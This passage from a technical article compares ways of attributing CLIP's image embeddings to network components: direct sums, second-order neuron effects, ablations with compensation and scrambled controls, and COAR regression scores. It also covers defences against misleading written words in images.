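The circuits include edges from one MLP layer to another, which the second-order effect leaves out. These circuits were up to ten times sparser than those found by earlier methods. But to keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in an attention layer one shared input. An edge into that layer therefore doesn't show which head used the vector, or whether the vector changed the attention weights or the information the head copied.

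### The choice of attention weights

Like the direct sum, the second-order effect takes the attention weights as measured and doesn't explain them. Gandelsman and colleagues list this as a limitation of the neuron paper. They trace neurons' effects only through the values that heads copy, and leave effects through the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, for future work.

A formula in Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, shows how this differs from a token's contribution. If token $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and would add $g_i$ points at full attention, the rate at which its attention score (the number before the softmax) changes the total is

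$$\alpha_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j\alpha_j g_j\Big)$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 each to a face patch worth 4 points and a lawn patch worth 0. Their contributions are 2 and 0, but their rates are +1 and −1. The lawn contributes nothing to the sum, but giving it more attention lowers the total. If both patches were worth 4 points, each would contribute 2 but both rates would be zero, as in the softmax effect that Edin and colleagues describe.

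A few neurons create CLIP's outlier tokens, which attract the class token's attention. These neurons probably influence the embedding by changing attention weights. Jiang and colleagues report that the encoder needs the outliers, either in some token or as a constant bias in the attention step. This suggests that much of the outliers' importance comes from their effect on attention. A second-order effect would include the vectors that heads copy from these tokens, but not the attention that the neurons draw away from other patches.

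Liu and colleagues also changed attention weights directly, to protect CLIP against misleading written words, such as "goose" on a picture of a cat. They used unlabelled images to find heads that respond mainly to written text. Then, as the encoder ran, they moved these heads' attention from the patches to the class token, without changing the encoder's learned matrices. Across five CLIP encoders and four sets of pictures with misleading words, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, with a loss of at most 1% on ordinary images. The attention weights themselves therefore affect CLIP's answers.

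### Interactions between components

The sum gives each component a separate vector, which hides cases where one component's output depends on another's. Suppose component A adds 5 points to the right class's score. Component B adds nothing while A works but adds 5 points if A is missing, and component C never adds anything. While A works, the sum shows the same zero contribution for B and C.

Gong and colleagues proved a general version of this for scores measured on the intact network. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, derivatives and effect when removed alone, so no score based only on these can distinguish them. One can find the backup by removing A first and then testing B and C again. In their GPT-2 example, removing the main heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

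Layers in vision models can interact even more strongly. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention layers with Mamba layers, another way of passing information between patches. They replaced layer outputs with their averages while the network was running. In the smallest model, doing this to all six attention layers at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from replacing each layer alone. Across three model sizes and both kinds of layer, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. The effect may differ in size in CLIP, because MambaVision has a different design.

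Second-order effects capture one kind of interaction, in which a head copies what a neuron writes. They don't show whether the neuron's activity depends on another neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that pushes CLIP towards "dog" but may stay inactive when another neuron pushes towards "frog". They suggest that this could make some of their misleading pictures less effective.

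### How late tokens got their content

Many layers have changed a patch token's vector by the time a late head reads it. The direct sum treats that vector as a single input, while the second-order effect separates out what each earlier neuron added to it. One could separate out the contributions of earlier attention heads in the same way. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* points out that a neuron's second-order effect still combines all the later heads.

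However, the neuron's activation is still measured rather than explained. If a neuron for snow is active on a patch, the second-order effect shows that later heads used its output, but not which earlier layers detected the snow or whether the evidence came from that patch or another part of the photo. Each step back explains one more layer but takes the activations of the layer before it as given.

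The activations are still useful for finding objects. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best matched a class name. This gave an mIoU of 59.0 on ImageNet-segmentation, compared with 58.1 for patch contributions in the same test. The neurons' maps covered more of each object than the patch contributions, which concentrated on its most distinctive parts.

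### When later layers compensate

Rerunning the network after removing a component includes all the routes that the direct effect omits. But the result combines what the component was doing with how the rest of the network reacts to losing it, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues measured this reaction in a language model. They recorded the direct effect of every layer, replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt, ran the remaining layers and recorded their direct effects again. Two changes made up for the loss. In some cases, another attention layer slightly later in the model contributed much more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading word lowered it less. For removals at layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation.

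The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so practice at working with missing parts doesn't explain the result. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to attribute an output to the original layer or to the layers that would have replaced it. A layer's total effect can be close to zero either because the layer is useless or because it has a good substitute.

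*Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* argues that compensation of this kind is passive. In the language models it covers, some components already counteract others in the intact network, in proportion to the others' output. Suppose A contributes 5 and B always contributes −0.6 times as much as A, so their total is 2. Setting A to zero also brings B from −3 to 0, so the total falls by 2 rather than 5. B follows the same rule before and after the change, although the smaller drop makes it look as if B repaired some of the damage. Replacing A with 1 instead of 0 would give a total of 0.4, so the result also depends on the inserted value. The evidence comes from a single task, in which the models judged statements true or false.

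Another difficulty is that a rerun may measure how fragile the network is at the ablated layer, rather than the importance of what the layer computes. Kousar and Zia tested this by comparing each real ablation with a scrambled one, which changed the layer's output by the same amount but assigned the changes to the wrong entries of the vector. If both do the same damage, the loss of the information that the layer computed can't explain it.

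In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablation was significantly more harmful than the scrambled one in only one of 12 layers. By contrast, in DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer and the tested model closest to CLIP's encoder, the real ablation was more harmful in five of 12 attention layers, by up to 4.2 points, and the scrambled one was more harmful in two. In the first layer, the scrambled ablation lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real one by only 1.4. Rerunning such a transformer with a layer ablated can therefore measure the effect of that layer's content, but the raw loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without a scrambled ablation for comparison.

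### Scores fitted to many random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, proposed a compromise between removing components one by one and testing every combination. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works in three steps for each image:

1. Switch off a random 5% or so of the network's components.
2. Run the network and record by how much the correct class beats the best wrong one.
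3. Repeat this many times, then use linear regression to give each component a score, so that adding up the scores predicts the results as well as possible.

Shah and colleagues applied this method to an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 with 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix. They estimated the scores from 200,000 random ablations and tested them on new ones. With 5% of the components switched off, the predicted and actual results had an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for scores from removing each component alone. With 10% switched off, the correlations fell to 0.58 and 0.39.

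The earlier example with components A, B and C shows what the regression adds. If each component is missing 5% of the time, independently of the others, removing A causes a 5-point drop only in the 5% of cases where B is missing too. A's average effect is therefore 0.25 points, and so is B's.

| Component | Direct contribution | Loss when removed alone | COAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (main) | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
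| B (backup) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C (unused) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct sum identifies the component that contributed in the intact network. Removing one component at a time misses both A and B. COAR detects that both matter, but not which one was active, and its low scores understate the effect of losing both. Its scores cover all routes and respond to interactions between components, but because they are linear, they can only average over those interactions.

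COAR also produces one number per component for a chosen output, whereas CLIP's decomposition produces a vector that one can compare with any text. Because COAR is fitted to reruns of the network with components switched off, its scores depend on how the components are switched off. Shah and colleagues say that setting weights to zero shifts the network into an unusual state rather than removing a component, so their scores predict the effects of that shift.

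The scores can still be useful for changing CLIP. Shah and colleagues used 15 pairs of images to find 300 components of a CLIP ViT-B/16 that made it vulnerable to words written on objects. Switching them off raised accuracy on new images with computer-added words from 51% to 89%, and on photos with real written words from 54% to 86%. This didn't reduce accuracy on images without such words.

### What the direct sum offers in return

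The omissions are consistent with what Gandelsman and colleagues originally claimed for the sum. Their 2023 paper calls the terms direct contributions and, right after introducing the equation, says that the equation ignores the indirect effects of one layer on another. A year later, the same three researchers developed the second-order measurement because they could learn so little about neurons from direct effects.

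The direct sum also takes much less computation than the alternatives. One run of the encoder gives every term for an image, while COAR needed 200,000 runs per image for the ImageNet transformer. Averaging the second-order effects layer by layer in ViT-L/14 took Gandelsman and colleagues five days on one A100 graphics processor, even with a tenth of the validation images.

The direct terms add up exactly to the embedding, unlike the effects measured by rerunning the encoder or COAR's predictions. They can also help with interventions in a running encoder. In one version of their defence against written words, Liu and colleagues redirect a head's attention only when the vector it adds to the class token is unusually long. This version kept the protection and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images.
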